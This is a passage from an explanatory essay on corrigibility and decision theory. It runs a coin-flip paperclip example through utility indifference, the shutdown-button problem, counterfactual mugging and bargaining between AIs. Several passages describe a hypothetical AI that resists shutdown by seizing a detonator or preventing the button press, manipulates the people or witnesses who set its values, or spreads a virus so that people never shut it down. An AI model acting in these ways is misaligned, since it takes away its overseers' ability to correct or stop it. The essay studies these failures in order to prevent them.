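Influence over the coin could also make an observer misread an agent's goals, but only to a limited extent. In Baccelli's model, the agent values outcomes the same way in every state and secretly does whatever makes its current bet most valuable. If it can ensure the coin lands heads, it may not care whether a bet gives it 10 paperclips on tails or only 5. But it never strictly prefers the 5, because probabilities can't be negative. A strict preference for fewer paperclips on tails is therefore evidence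 of something like the coin-dependent function, even if the agent may be tampering with the coin.

### What a constant cannot remove

The shifted function makes the agent indifferent between heads and tails only if it will see the result. If the coin stays hidden, the agent has to choose one number of paperclips for both branches. Making n is worth

p · n + (1 − p) · (100 − n),

so the best choice is 100 if p is above 1/2 and none if p is below. The table gives the value of the best choice under each function.

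| Probability of heads | Original function, coin seen | Shifted function, coin seen | Original function, coin hidden | Shifted function, coin hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

With the shifted function and a hidden coin, moving p from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4 raises expected utility by 10. The agent wants to know how the coin lands, and a biased coin is easier to predict than a fair one. It doesn't care which side comes up, so it would be equally happy with a two-headed or a two-tailed coin.

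No other constant solves this. If we add c on tails, the value changes with p at a rate of −c when p is below 1/2 and 200 − c when p is above 1/2. To make the agent indifferent to p everywhere, c would have to be both 0 and 200.

### Armstrong's utility indifference

A more flexible method adjusts the compensation to what the agent has already done. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turns against humanity. An AI that minds being blown up has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong wanted to remove this reason without having to work out how much the AI values turning against humanity.

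His method uses a random event with two possible results, X = 0 and X = 1. We group together all the worlds that have the same history up to the event. Within a group E, let E0 be the worlds where X = 0 and E1 the worlds where X = 1, and let U(E0) and U(E1) be the average utilities of these two sets, weighted by probability. The new function v is the same as the old function u, except that in worlds where X = 1,

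v(world) = u(world) − U(E1) + U(E0).

The first two terms on the right cancel when averaged over E1, leaving U(E0). The AI therefore expects the same utility from either result, whatever it did before the event. If the explosives go off when X = 1, it gains nothing by preventing this.

An agent that keeps its steel until it sees the coin can get 100 on heads (X = 0) and 0 on tails (X = 1), so the compensation on tails is 100, as in the shifted function. If the agent has already made m paperclips, it can still get 100 on heads but only −m on tails, so the compensation rises to 100 + m. If the compensation were fixed at 100, tails would be worth m less than heads, and the agent would again prefer heads.

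The method also works if the coin stays hidden. Suppose the agent commits to making n paperclips before the flip. Its utility is then n on heads and −n on tails. Adding compensation of 2n on tails makes the commitment worth n whatever p is. The agent therefore makes 100 paperclips and gains nothing by filing the coin to bias it.

The compensated agent commits to 100 paperclips before the flip, as it would if it were certain of heads, and it would do so even if the probability of heads were 0.01. Armstrong proves that its decisions before the flip are the same whatever that probability is. This is the purpose of the method, but it means the agent ignores the odds even when they matter. With a fair coin, the original agent required at least 50 stamps to run the factory before seeing the result, but the compensated agent will do it for one. It acts on its preference for fewer paperclips on tails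 only after it has seen tails, when it may be too late.

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an event uncertain only because of someone's ignorance. The probability of a quantum result stays constant, whereas an AI can learn more about an ordinary coin. If the AI learned beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, calculating the compensation would require dividing zero by zero. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite its utility function might keep the compensation but undermine its purpose, for example by giving betrayal a higher utility in worlds where the random event never happens.

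### Rewards that depend on events

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) distinguish three aims of indifference methods. The first is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event. The second, which they call effective disbelief, is to make the agent behave as if an event could never happen. The third is a seamless transition, in which the agent changes from one reward function to another without having tried to cause or prevent the change.

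They call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can affect its expected probability. A compound reward adds up several rewards, each multiplied by an indicator that is 1 if a certain unriggable event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The coin-dependent function has this form:

U = I(heads) · n + I(tails) · (−n).

It counts as a compound reward if the coin has already landed, but not if the agent can file the coin.

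In their example of a riggable event, a robot gives wristbands to adults at the entrance to a concert and later serves drinks. It gets 1 for serving someone with a wristband, −1 for serving someone without one, and 0 for not serving. It also loses 1 if it asks for ID or if a human finds that it made a mistake, but humans check only 1 per cent of the guests. If the robot had only these last two penalties to avoid, it would give a wristband to everyone who looked old enough. Because it is also rewarded for serving drinks, it gives one to everyone.

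For the robot, a guest with a wristband is worth 1 and a guest without one is worth 0, the same imbalance as between heads and tails. Giving it 1 for correctly refusing a drink would remove the imbalance. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose basing the reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. That depends only on the guest's age, so handing out more wristbands doesn't increase the reward. For the coin, the corresponding function would depend on how the coin would have landed if the agent had left it alone.

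The drawback is that people can't use a counterfactual event to control the agent in the actual world. The two authors therefore suggest another method, which rewards the robot for its decisions about drinks only when a human has checked the guest's ID. The robot can't influence or know in advance which guests humans will check, so it has to treat every guest as someone who might be checked.

They also use a coin to explain effective disbelief. Suppose an agent gets the same reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it does. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. An agent that was certain of tails would do the same, so fixing the reward for one outcome has the same effect as removing that outcome from the agent's beliefs.

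### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies a two-branch utility function to a shutdown button. The paper defines an AI as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In its model, the agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then acts again. The agent's utility function is a normal function if the programmers don't press the button and a shutdown function if they do. The simplest shutdown function assigns a constant c to shutting down and a lower value to anything else.

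Any such c makes the agent shut down once somebody has pressed the button. Before then, c works like the constant on tails. If it is too low, the agent will make sacrifices to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will make sacrifices to get them to press it, and might do something harmful to provoke them. Setting c equal to the utility available without shutdown removes both motives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it won a lottery, for example, it would again have a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

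Soares and colleagues therefore adapted Armstrong's idea and added a compensation to the shutdown branch:

f(a) = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody presses.

Both expectations assume that the agent's first action is a. With this compensation, the agent won't give up anything to change the probability of shutdown, and it still shuts down if somebody presses the button. It chooses its first action to maximise expected normal utility on the assumption that nobody presses the button.

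One defect is that the agent doesn't prepare for shutdown. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so, however bad runaway machines are according to the shutdown function, because the compensation makes up for any loss in the shutdown branch. The coin-dependent agent with Armstrong's compensation neglects the tails branch in the same way when it runs the factory early for a single stamp.

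Soares and colleagues illustrate another defect with a coin flip that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches the flip, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else will press the button, so an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. The expected normal utility without a press is then 10, and the compensation makes shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely.

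They compared this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory. They thought that reasoning about counterfactuals might solve it, but considered the neglect of shutdown harder to fix, because compensating for losses in one branch is central to the method.

Armstrong's original version can avoid the problem with the arm if the agent can't influence the random event, because the agent then can't make the event coincide with bad luck. But Soares and colleagues note that the agent still takes bad gambles. In our example, it would accept a bet that wins one stamp on heads and loses a thousand on tails, even if heads had a probability of only 0.01.

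*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes later attempts. One, by Holtman in 2020, adds a term to the utility function that cancels the expected effect of a change of goals.

### A past result and a later answer

A button press, unlike the original coin flip, happens after the agent has started to act. So does any report or human decision that determines what an agent values.

Suppose a fair coin has landed and an honest witness will report how it landed. The coin-dependent agent values her report at 50, the same as seeing the coin itself. If someone bribed her to say "heads" whatever she saw, the agent would learn nothing from her report, so it would be worth 0. The agent would therefore give up as many as 50 stamps to prevent the bribe.

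Another agent has utility n if the witness says "heads" and −n if she says "tails". If it leaves her alone, its expected utility is also 50. But if it bribes her to say "heads", it can make 100 paperclips and get a utility of 100, so it would pay up to 50 stamps for the bribe. The two agents behave identically when the witness is honest and incorruptible. They differ when she can be bribed, because the coin-dependent agent uses her report as evidence, while for the other agent the report determines what paperclips are worth.

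Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examines how an agent that learns its values from people might manipulate what it learns. The agent considers several utility functions u and weights each by the probability that it is correct. If C(u) means that u is correct, the agent should choose the act a that maximises

Σ P(w given a) · Σ u(w) · P(C(u) given w),

where the first sum runs over worlds w and the second over the candidate functions.

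In his example, the agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it gives equal probability to two utility functions, the number of cakes and the number of deaths. If it asks which is correct and acts on the answer, its expected utility is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, so it should ask.

Armstrong points out that a small change to the formula reverses this. Suppose the probability that a function is correct depends only on the act, not on the world that results. The agent then uses its present, evenly divided values to judge everything it will do after asking. The cake is worth 0.5 and the three deaths 1.5, so asking is worth 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1.5 = 1, and the agent prefers not to ask.

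Even with the correct formula, an agent whose values depend on whether it asks can have a reason not to ask. If it can foresee that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values remain evenly divided and the three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking.

This can't happen if a past coin flip determines which function is correct. An agent that could foresee the answer "cake" would already know how the coin landed, so it would place no value on causing three deaths, whether or not it asked. In Armstrong's example, there is no such fact to know in advance, because the function valuing only cakes becomes correct when somebody gives that answer.

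Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, which says that no act may change the expected probability that a function is correct. An honest answer satisfies this, since it moves the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1 with equal chances. But the condition isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent can produce three of either cakes or deaths but only one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. With evenly divided values, it will choose the easier option and expects 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. If somebody tells it that the correct value is whichever is harder to satisfy, it will produce only one cake or one death, and it expects 1. It would rather not be told, although each function keeps a probability of 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which option is easier.

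The coin-dependent function meets even the stronger condition if the coin has already landed. The agent can choose how much to learn about the coin, but it can't expect learning to shift its probability in a particular direction.

A utility function that depends on what people really want, instead of on what they say or which button they press, would have a similar advantage. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes the Off-Switch Game, a result in which an AI that is maximising a human's utility, but is uncertain what that is, accepts being switched off. The human's decision serves as evidence, like the honest witness's report. But the result assumes that the AI is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which is hard to achieve. Soares and colleagues give an example of failure in which programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The AI may have reason to learn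 whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

### Indifference and sensible bets

Bad gambles like these can also arise without Armstrong's compensation. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that two appealing conditions conflict for any utility function that doesn't value everything equally.

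Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer act A to act B if A has higher expected utility both given that an event happens and given that it doesn't. This prevents the agent from giving up expected utility in both cases to change the event's probability. The sane pure bets condition requires that, if two acts give the event the same probability, the agent prefer the one with higher expected utility overall.

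In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is so good at arguing for peace that the country he visits will probably surrender. He also charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected utility |
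|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

When the courier goes to Northland, sane pure bets require the agent to bet on Southland, which will probably win. But weak indifference requires it to prefer sending the courier to Southland with the same bet, because it then avoids the fee whoever wins. With the courier going to Southland, sane pure bets require the agent to prefer betting on Northland, and weak indifference requires it to prefer sending the courier to Northland with that bet. This is the first row of the table again, so the agent's preferences form a cycle.

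An agent that maximises the expectation of a utility function always satisfies the betting condition for that function, so it must sometimes violate weak indifference. With the shifted function and a hidden coin, an agent that leaves p at 0.5 and makes 100 paperclips gets 100 on heads and 0 on tails. If it gives up one stamp to raise p to 0.6, it gets 99 on heads and −1 on tails. The agent is worse off on both results, so weak indifference forbids the trade, but the trade raises its expected utility from 50 to 59. An agent with Armstrong's compensation would refuse to give up the stamp, but it makes bad bets by the standard of the original function.

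Given the proof, any solution to the shutdown problem must violate one of the conditions, ideally in a limited way that people can predict. A commenter replied that we shouldn't want the betting condition anyway. Suppose an AI could improve human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If both plans carry almost no risk of shutdown and the virus works sooner, the condition requires the AI to release the virus. This is a strong objection to treating the condition as a safety requirement, but it doesn't affect the proof that the two conditions are incompatible.

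### Preferences within branches only

Elliott Thornley (EJT) proposed in 2024 that designers let the agent's preferences be incomplete instead, and he developed the idea in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, under which an agent has a preference between two histories only if they have the same length. Shutdown ends a history, so the agent may prefer to make more paperclips before a given shutdown time, but it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one.

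If we applied the idea to the coin, the agent would prefer (heads, 100) to (heads, 50) and (tails, 0) to (tails, 50), but would have no preference between a heads outcome and a tails outcome. Adding a constant to the utilities on one branch would make no difference, because the agent never compares outcomes across branches.

The agent has a preferential gap between filing the coin and leaving it alone, and no improvement within a branch would make it prefer either option. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would have a reason to file the coin as soon as its prospects on heads improved. Thornley defines a lack of preference between options as choosing at random between them.

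*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. An agent could move onto certain squares to press a button that extended the game. The training rewarded agents for doing well at each game length and for varying the length instead of favouring one. The agents learned to do both almost as well as possible, though a gridworld offers far fewer ways to resist shutdown than the real world does.

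An agent that chooses randomly between guaranteed outcomes still needs a rule for choosing between acts that could each lead to several trajectory lengths. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely its acts make each length. It then behaves as if it were certain that it can't affect when it will be shut down, so it won't give anything up to delay or hasten shutdown.

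An agent that treated the war this way would satisfy weak indifference, so it would have to violate the betting condition. Suppose it gave each side's victory a fixed weight of 1/2 and sent the courier to Northland. A bet on Northland would score 0.5 · 1.0 + 0.5 · 0.0 = 0.5, and a bet on Southland would score 0.5 · (−0.1) + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.4. The agent would therefore bet on Northland, which has only a 0.1 chance of winning. By the actual probabilities, that bet has an expected score of 0.1, compared with 0.8 for a bet on Southland.

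## When one branch depends on what the agent would do in the other

So far, the agent could plan for heads and tails separately, because nothing it did on tails changed what happened on heads. A predictor can make what happens on heads depend on what the agent would do on tails. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest predictor called Omega can work out what you would do in situations that never arise. It tosses a fair coin, which comes up tails, and asks you for $100. It tells you that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Paying now gets you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who pays had an expected value of 0.5 · 10,000 − 0.5 · 100 = $4,950.

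### A mugging for paperclips

Suppose a predictor of this kind owns the only factory and no paperclips exist yet. If the coin landed tails, the predictor asks the agent to let it make 10 paperclips. If the coin landed heads, the predictor makes 100 paperclips when it predicts that the agent would have consented on tails, and none otherwise.

For the coin-dependent agent, a policy of consenting is worth 0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 10 = 45. Refusing leaves no paperclips on either result and is worth 0. Before it knows how the coin landed, the agent would give up as many as 45 stamps to bind itself to consent. Once the agent has seen tails, consenting is worth −10 and refusing 0, so an agent that updates on what it has seen and then picks the best act will refuse. The predictor foresees this and makes nothing on heads.

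Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that each act has a fixed outcome in each state, whereas the predictor makes the outcome on heads depend on how the agent would respond to seeing tails.

A plain maximiser faces the same conflict, so the coin-dependent function isn't the cause. Suppose that 10 paperclips exist if the coin landed tails and none if it landed heads. On tails, the predictor asks the maximiser for permission to melt the 10. On heads, the predictor makes 100 if it predicts that the maximiser would have agreed on tails. Before the maximiser sees the coin, agreeing has an expected value of 0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 0 = 50 paperclips and refusing has an expected value of 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 10 = 5, so agreeing is again better by 45. After seeing tails, the maximiser would rather keep the 10 paperclips.

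The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability r, whichever policy the agent has, consenting is worth 50r − 5 paperclips. Refusing is worth 50(1 − r), because the predictor sometimes makes 100 paperclips for an agent that would have refused. Consenting is better if r is above 0.55. A predictor that checks only whether consent is more likely than not can be exploited. An agent that used a random number the predictor couldn't foresee to consent with probability 0.51 would still get 100 paperclips on heads but lose only 5.1 on average on tails, for an expected value of 47.45.

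### Choosing by the prior

An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by its prior beliefs, even after it learns which branch it is in. So it consents on tails without having bound itself beforehand. When the branches aren't linked, it acts like an agent that updates.

One argument for choosing this way is that an agent that updates would, before the flip, replace itself with a successor that consents if it could. An updateless agent has no reason to replace itself here. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, which it calls "tiling", and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

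People on both sides generally agree that an agent should bind itself beforehand if it can. They disagree about what it should do if it didn't and has now seen tails. It wants no paperclips on tails, and consenting will produce 10. An objector can accept that committing earlier would have been a good idea and still ask why the agent should act as though it had. The updateless answer is that a rational agent tries to do best across both branches, not only in the one where it finds itself.

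A symmetrical version of the problem makes this answer more persuasive. Suppose the predictor asks for 10 stamps however the coin landed, and gives the agent 100 stamps if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the 10 on the other result. An agent that ignores the other branch refuses on either result and gets nothing. An agent that hands over the stamps on either result gains 90. The refusing agent does worse however the coin landed, so it can't defend itself, as it could in the original mugging, by saying that it did well in the branch that happened.

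If an updateless agent ranks whole policies by expected utility, its preferences between policies satisfy independence, even though on tails it accepts 10 paperclips while ranking (tails, 0) above (tails, 10). Independence applies to mixtures that share the same third lottery. These two options don't share one, because accepting comes with 100 paperclips on heads and refusing comes with none. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) suggests that the agents most stable under their own reflection may be precisely those that violate the axiom, but this choice is not an example of a violation.

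A more serious objection is that the prior may be poor. The agent can plan for evidence it foresees, for instance by consenting unless it finds proof that the predictor never makes anything on heads, but not for an idea it hadn't thought of when it fixed its prior. If it stops revising its policy too early, it may keep following one it would have rejected after a little more thought.

The danger is greatest when several agents try to commit first. Suppose two agents dispute 100 stamps. If one demands them all and the other gives way, the first gets 100 and the second gets none. If both give way, they get 50 each, and if both demand everything, they fight and each loses 100. An agent that thinks its opponent is 80 per cent likely to give way expects 0.8 · 100 − 0.2 · 100 = 60 from demanding everything, and 0.8 · 50 = 40 from giving way. It could avoid a fight by waiting to see what its opponent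 does, but an opponent that foresaw this would demand everything. Both agents therefore have a reason to commit to demanding everything before they learn more about each other, and if both do, they fight.

An updateless agent can learn anything and still act as its prior policy requires, but it must decide in advance which information may change its actions. If it uses all its later knowledge to make that decision, it is updating again, and if it uses none, it is relying on whatever it happened to believe at the start. The instruction to "be updateless" is therefore incomplete, because nobody has found a general rule for which later knowledge to use.

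### Utilities over several programs

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced what people later called updateless decision theory, describes the agent as a piece of code, S, that takes all its memories and observations as an input X and returns an output Y. The physical world is a program that runs S at some point. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its world can care about several of them, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Its utility function assigns a number to each vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where each Ei is the complete history of what happens when Pi runs.

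When S receives X, it considers each possible output, estimates how likely each vector would be if it returned that output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets the probability of a program to 0 because of something it has observed.

The coin needs two programs, one in which it landed heads and one in which it landed tails. If we reduce their histories to the numbers of paperclips h and t, the coin-dependent function with a fair coin becomes

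U(h, t) = 0.5h − 0.5t.

In the mugging, the heads program contains a subroutine that predicts what S will return on the input "tails", so S's answer to "tails" affects both histories. Consenting produces ⟨100, 10⟩, worth 45, and refusing produces ⟨0, 0⟩, worth 0. Without that subroutine, h would be the same for both answers, so S would compare only the values of t and refuse.

Dai uses an urn example to show that this procedure can reproduce ordinary learning. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S states a probability that the ball will be red, and its predictions are scored with a logarithmic rule. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated its beliefs after each draw would give the same answers.

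According to Dai, if what the agent wants in one program is independent of what happens in another, we can split its utility function into a probability for each program and a utility for each program's history. The coin-dependent function can be split this way because its heads term, 0.5h, doesn't depend on t, and its tails term, −0.5t, doesn't depend on h. We can read these terms as a probability of 1/2 for each result with utilities of h and −t, or as any other combination that gives the same choices.

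Other functions don't split. Suppose an agent wants paperclips on heads only if it would have made none on tails:

W(h, t) = h if t = 0
W(h, t) = 0 if t is greater than 0.

This agent violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose one act makes 10 paperclips on heads and another makes 5. If both make none on tails, they are worth 10 and 5, and the agent strictly prefers the first. If both make 100 on tails, each is worth 0 and the agent is indifferent. Changing the result that the acts share on tails has changed the agent's preference between them, which the principle forbids.

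Replacing 5 paperclips with 10 on heads adds 5 to W when t is 0 and nothing when t is 100. If W were the sum of one term for heads and another for tails, the increase would be the same for every t. So no choice of probabilities and state-dependent utilities can produce W, though they can produce the coin-dependent function.

W still satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if we treat each vector ⟨h, t⟩ as a single outcome, because it gives every outcome a finite number. But an agent with W can't ignore tails after seeing heads, because to know whether it wants paperclips now, it must know what it would have done if the coin had landed tails.

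### If both results happen

A preference like W is easier to understand if both branches exist. In the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. If a quantum measurement replaces the coin flip, some successors of the agent see heads and others see tails. David Deutsch argued that a rational agent in such a universe would still maximise expected utility, using the weights that quantum mechanics gives to the branches as probabilities, and David Wallace developed the argument further.

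Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that if all the branches are real, an agent can have preferences about the whole set. Rationality governs how an agent acts on its preferences, but it doesn't require the agent to prefer the set with the highest weighted sum. Ordinarily, only one result happens and the agent is uncertain which, but in Everett's universe, choosing for the branches is more like choosing for a group of people.

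Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes six children better off and nobody worse off, but many people would still call it worse because it is unfair. Someone could similarly object to a set of branches in which most successors gain and one does not.

Price also suggests a principle of first doing no harm, under which the agent should not knowingly let any successor's utility fall below a set level. Suppose the agent in the mugging sets this level at 0. Consenting gives its successors utilities of 100 on heads and −10 on tails, and refusing gives both 0. The agent refuses even before the measurement, although consenting has the higher weighted sum. Its later self on tails also wants to refuse, so the two do not conflict.

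Hilary Greaves treats the weights as a measure of how much an agent should care about each branch. She had already noticed that an agent could have other preferences about the whole set of branches, but Price thinks she underestimated how much this matters. His examples don't show that the weighted sum is a bad rule, but they do mean that anyone who claims rationality requires it needs to argue for it.

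The coin-dependent agent can use the weighted sum. Each branch has its own paperclips, so the two terms don't cancel as they did for merged copies sharing one pile. After seeing tails, the agent can still care about the heads branch, because it has learned which branch it is in, not that the other doesn't exist. If it does care, and takes its consent to settle what the predictor foresaw, then by consenting it gives up 10 paperclips in one real branch to gain 100 in another. If the coin landed only one way, there is no other branch to benefit.

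### Bargains between branches

In the mugging, the agents in the two branches have the same utility function and rank policies the same way before the flip. Agents need to bargain if the coin determines which of them exists. In *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a scientist, Alice, has two AIs that differ only in their goals. One is aligned with human values and the other maximises paperclips. She flips a coin to decide which to start. It lands heads, so she starts the aligned AI, which learns about the flip years later. The problem is whether it should do something for the paperclip maximiser that never ran.

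The commenter cousin_it described a deal that both AIs would want before the flip. Whichever AI runs would give 60 per cent of the universe to paperclips and 40 per cent to people. The paperclip maximiser cares only about its expected share, which rises from 50 per cent to 60. Humanity may prefer a guaranteed 40 per cent to an even chance of all or nothing, because the first resources meet its most important needs.

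Neither AI can watch the other keep its promise. In cousin_it's proposal, they know each other's source code, and each keeps its side if it can find a short enough proof that one will keep the deal exactly when the other does. A version of Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability, ensures that both find the proof. If either tries to cheat, the statement is no longer provable and there is no deal. This makes the promises depend on each other, but it doesn't give the friendly AI a reason to care about a branch that didn't happen. Another commenter pointed out that a friendly AI that cares only about its own universe has no reason to waste half of it on paperclips.

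Such deals don't require a coin. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) considers agents in parts of a large universe that can't affect each other. If they reason similarly, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that others will too. He models this as bargaining with incomplete information, since the agents must settle on a compromise without knowing one another's values or circumstances.

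Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes two agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Dai let a digit of pi decide which of them controls the universe, but a physical coin makes the first step simpler. If it lands heads, the paperclip maximiser controls a universe that can hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it lands tails, the staple maximiser controls one that can hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

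If each agent keeps what it controls, the paperclip maximiser expects 0.5 · 10¹⁰ paperclips. If they agree to exchange control, it gets none on heads but expects 0.5 · 10²⁰ overall, which is ten billion times as many. The staple maximiser gains equally, so both want the exchange before the coin lands. Once it has landed heads, the staple maximiser has nothing left to offer, and a paperclip maximiser that updates on the result will keep control.

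Armstrong used this kind of case against John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Before the flip, that deal is the exchange. After heads, the paperclip maximiser already has the best result it can get, so no deal gives it a gain and it keeps everything. Armstrong concluded that a rule whose answer changes like this can't be right.

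The defender of the rule that Alice's and Carol's AIs should care only about features of the world disagreed. She saw this as another counterfactual mugging and thought the two sides should apply Nash's solution to their prior beliefs and keep to the result. The paperclip maximiser would then fill its universe with staples. This removes the inconsistency only for agents that already accept updateless choice.

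She wasn't certain that Nash's solution was correct, and suggested maximising a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities, with a fixed weight for each agent that reflects its bargaining power. With a weight of 1 on each paperclip and each staple, the pair would prefer 10²⁰ staples to 10¹⁰ paperclips on heads, both before and after the flip. The weights have to compensate for the scale of each utility function, which is the same difficulty as with n and −10n earlier.

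### When the other branch is impossible

Dai's original version uses the millionth digit of pi. The paperclip maximiser has control because the digit is odd, and it checks the calculation itself. The staple maximiser still asks for control, arguing that before either knew the digit, they would have agreed to exchange it.

Uncertainty about such a digit is logical uncertainty, because the answer follows from mathematics but the agent hasn't worked it out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, although only one of them is possible.

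Suppose we replace the coin in the running example with the millionth digit, so that the agent's utility is n if the digit is odd and −n if it is even. Until it calculates the digit, the agent can give each answer a probability of 1/2 and choose exactly like the coin-dependent agent. But the digit is odd in every possible world, so the agent's utility is always n, and by the strict definition it is a plain maximiser even before it knows this. It gives a probability of 1/2 to the digit being even, which is true in no possible world. Dai's decision theory assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies such beliefs, and leaves open how it would work.

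Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* considers how a predictor could find out what an agent would do if a digit were different. The predictor could find the part of the agent's program that checks whether the digit is odd, reverse its answer and run the rest. This is much like changing the program's record of how a coin landed.

A commenter objected that the question has no objective answer when the fact is mathematical. Nobody can say what a program would do if 1 were even without first deciding which other parts of arithmetic to change, so the predictor's answer would depend on how the predictor was written. The commenter allowed that we can instead ask what the program would do if someone told it that the digit was odd, and answer that by running it with that input. A mugging based on this second question works for digits as well as for coins.

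It remains unclear whether the agent should consent. One commenter on Dai's problem argued that it should keep control. On this argument, an agent that sees how a physical coin landed learns which branch it is in, and the other branch may count for as much as before, whereas an agent that calculates a digit learns that the other branch doesn't exist, so nothing there can have any value.

The opposing argument considers an AI that can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a successor that can. In the paperclip version, if the digit is even, the predictor will ask the successor to accept 10 paperclips. If it's odd, the predictor won't ask. Being asked reveals that the digit is even, so the successor can't make its consent depend on the digit, and the AI only has to decide whether its successor should consent or refuse. By the AI's present beliefs, a successor that consents is worth 45,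 as with the coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) concludes that the AI would probably want its successor to pay even when faced with a proof of how the digit turned out.

Someone added that about half of all such digits are odd, so an agent that always consents does better over many muggings. The reply was that this changes the problem. With a thousand different digits, some of the muggings end with 100 paperclips, and the gains from consenting outweigh the losses in the actual world. With a single digit, no such gain exists anywhere if the digit is even. The commenter who had argued for keeping control changed sides more than once and finally admitted being confused about what to do.

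Dai asked how far back an agent should go. If it should honour a deal that it would have made before it knew the millionth digit, perhaps it should also honour one that it would have made before it knew the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. The moment before the flip is an obvious starting point for a physical coin, but mathematics has no equivalent, and an agent that knew no arithmetic couldn't evaluate the deal. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that a designer would have to supply a prior over mathematical statements, expressing the designer's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring".

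One compromise is to ignore observations when choosing a policy but use the results of calculations. Such an agent would consent when a coin landed tails and refuse when it had worked out that the digit was even. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Judged by its beliefs before the calculation, it would lose 45 in the digit version. One proponent of this compromise accepted that kind of loss.

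In Dai's practical example, two people building an AI together disagree about its goals. They can agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, though the weights will probably look wrong once they know how powerful the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each goal. Or they can program both functions into it separately and let it work out the weights later, once it has more information. But by then one side may have nothing to offer the other, so a deal that both would have accepted before they knew this may no longer be available.
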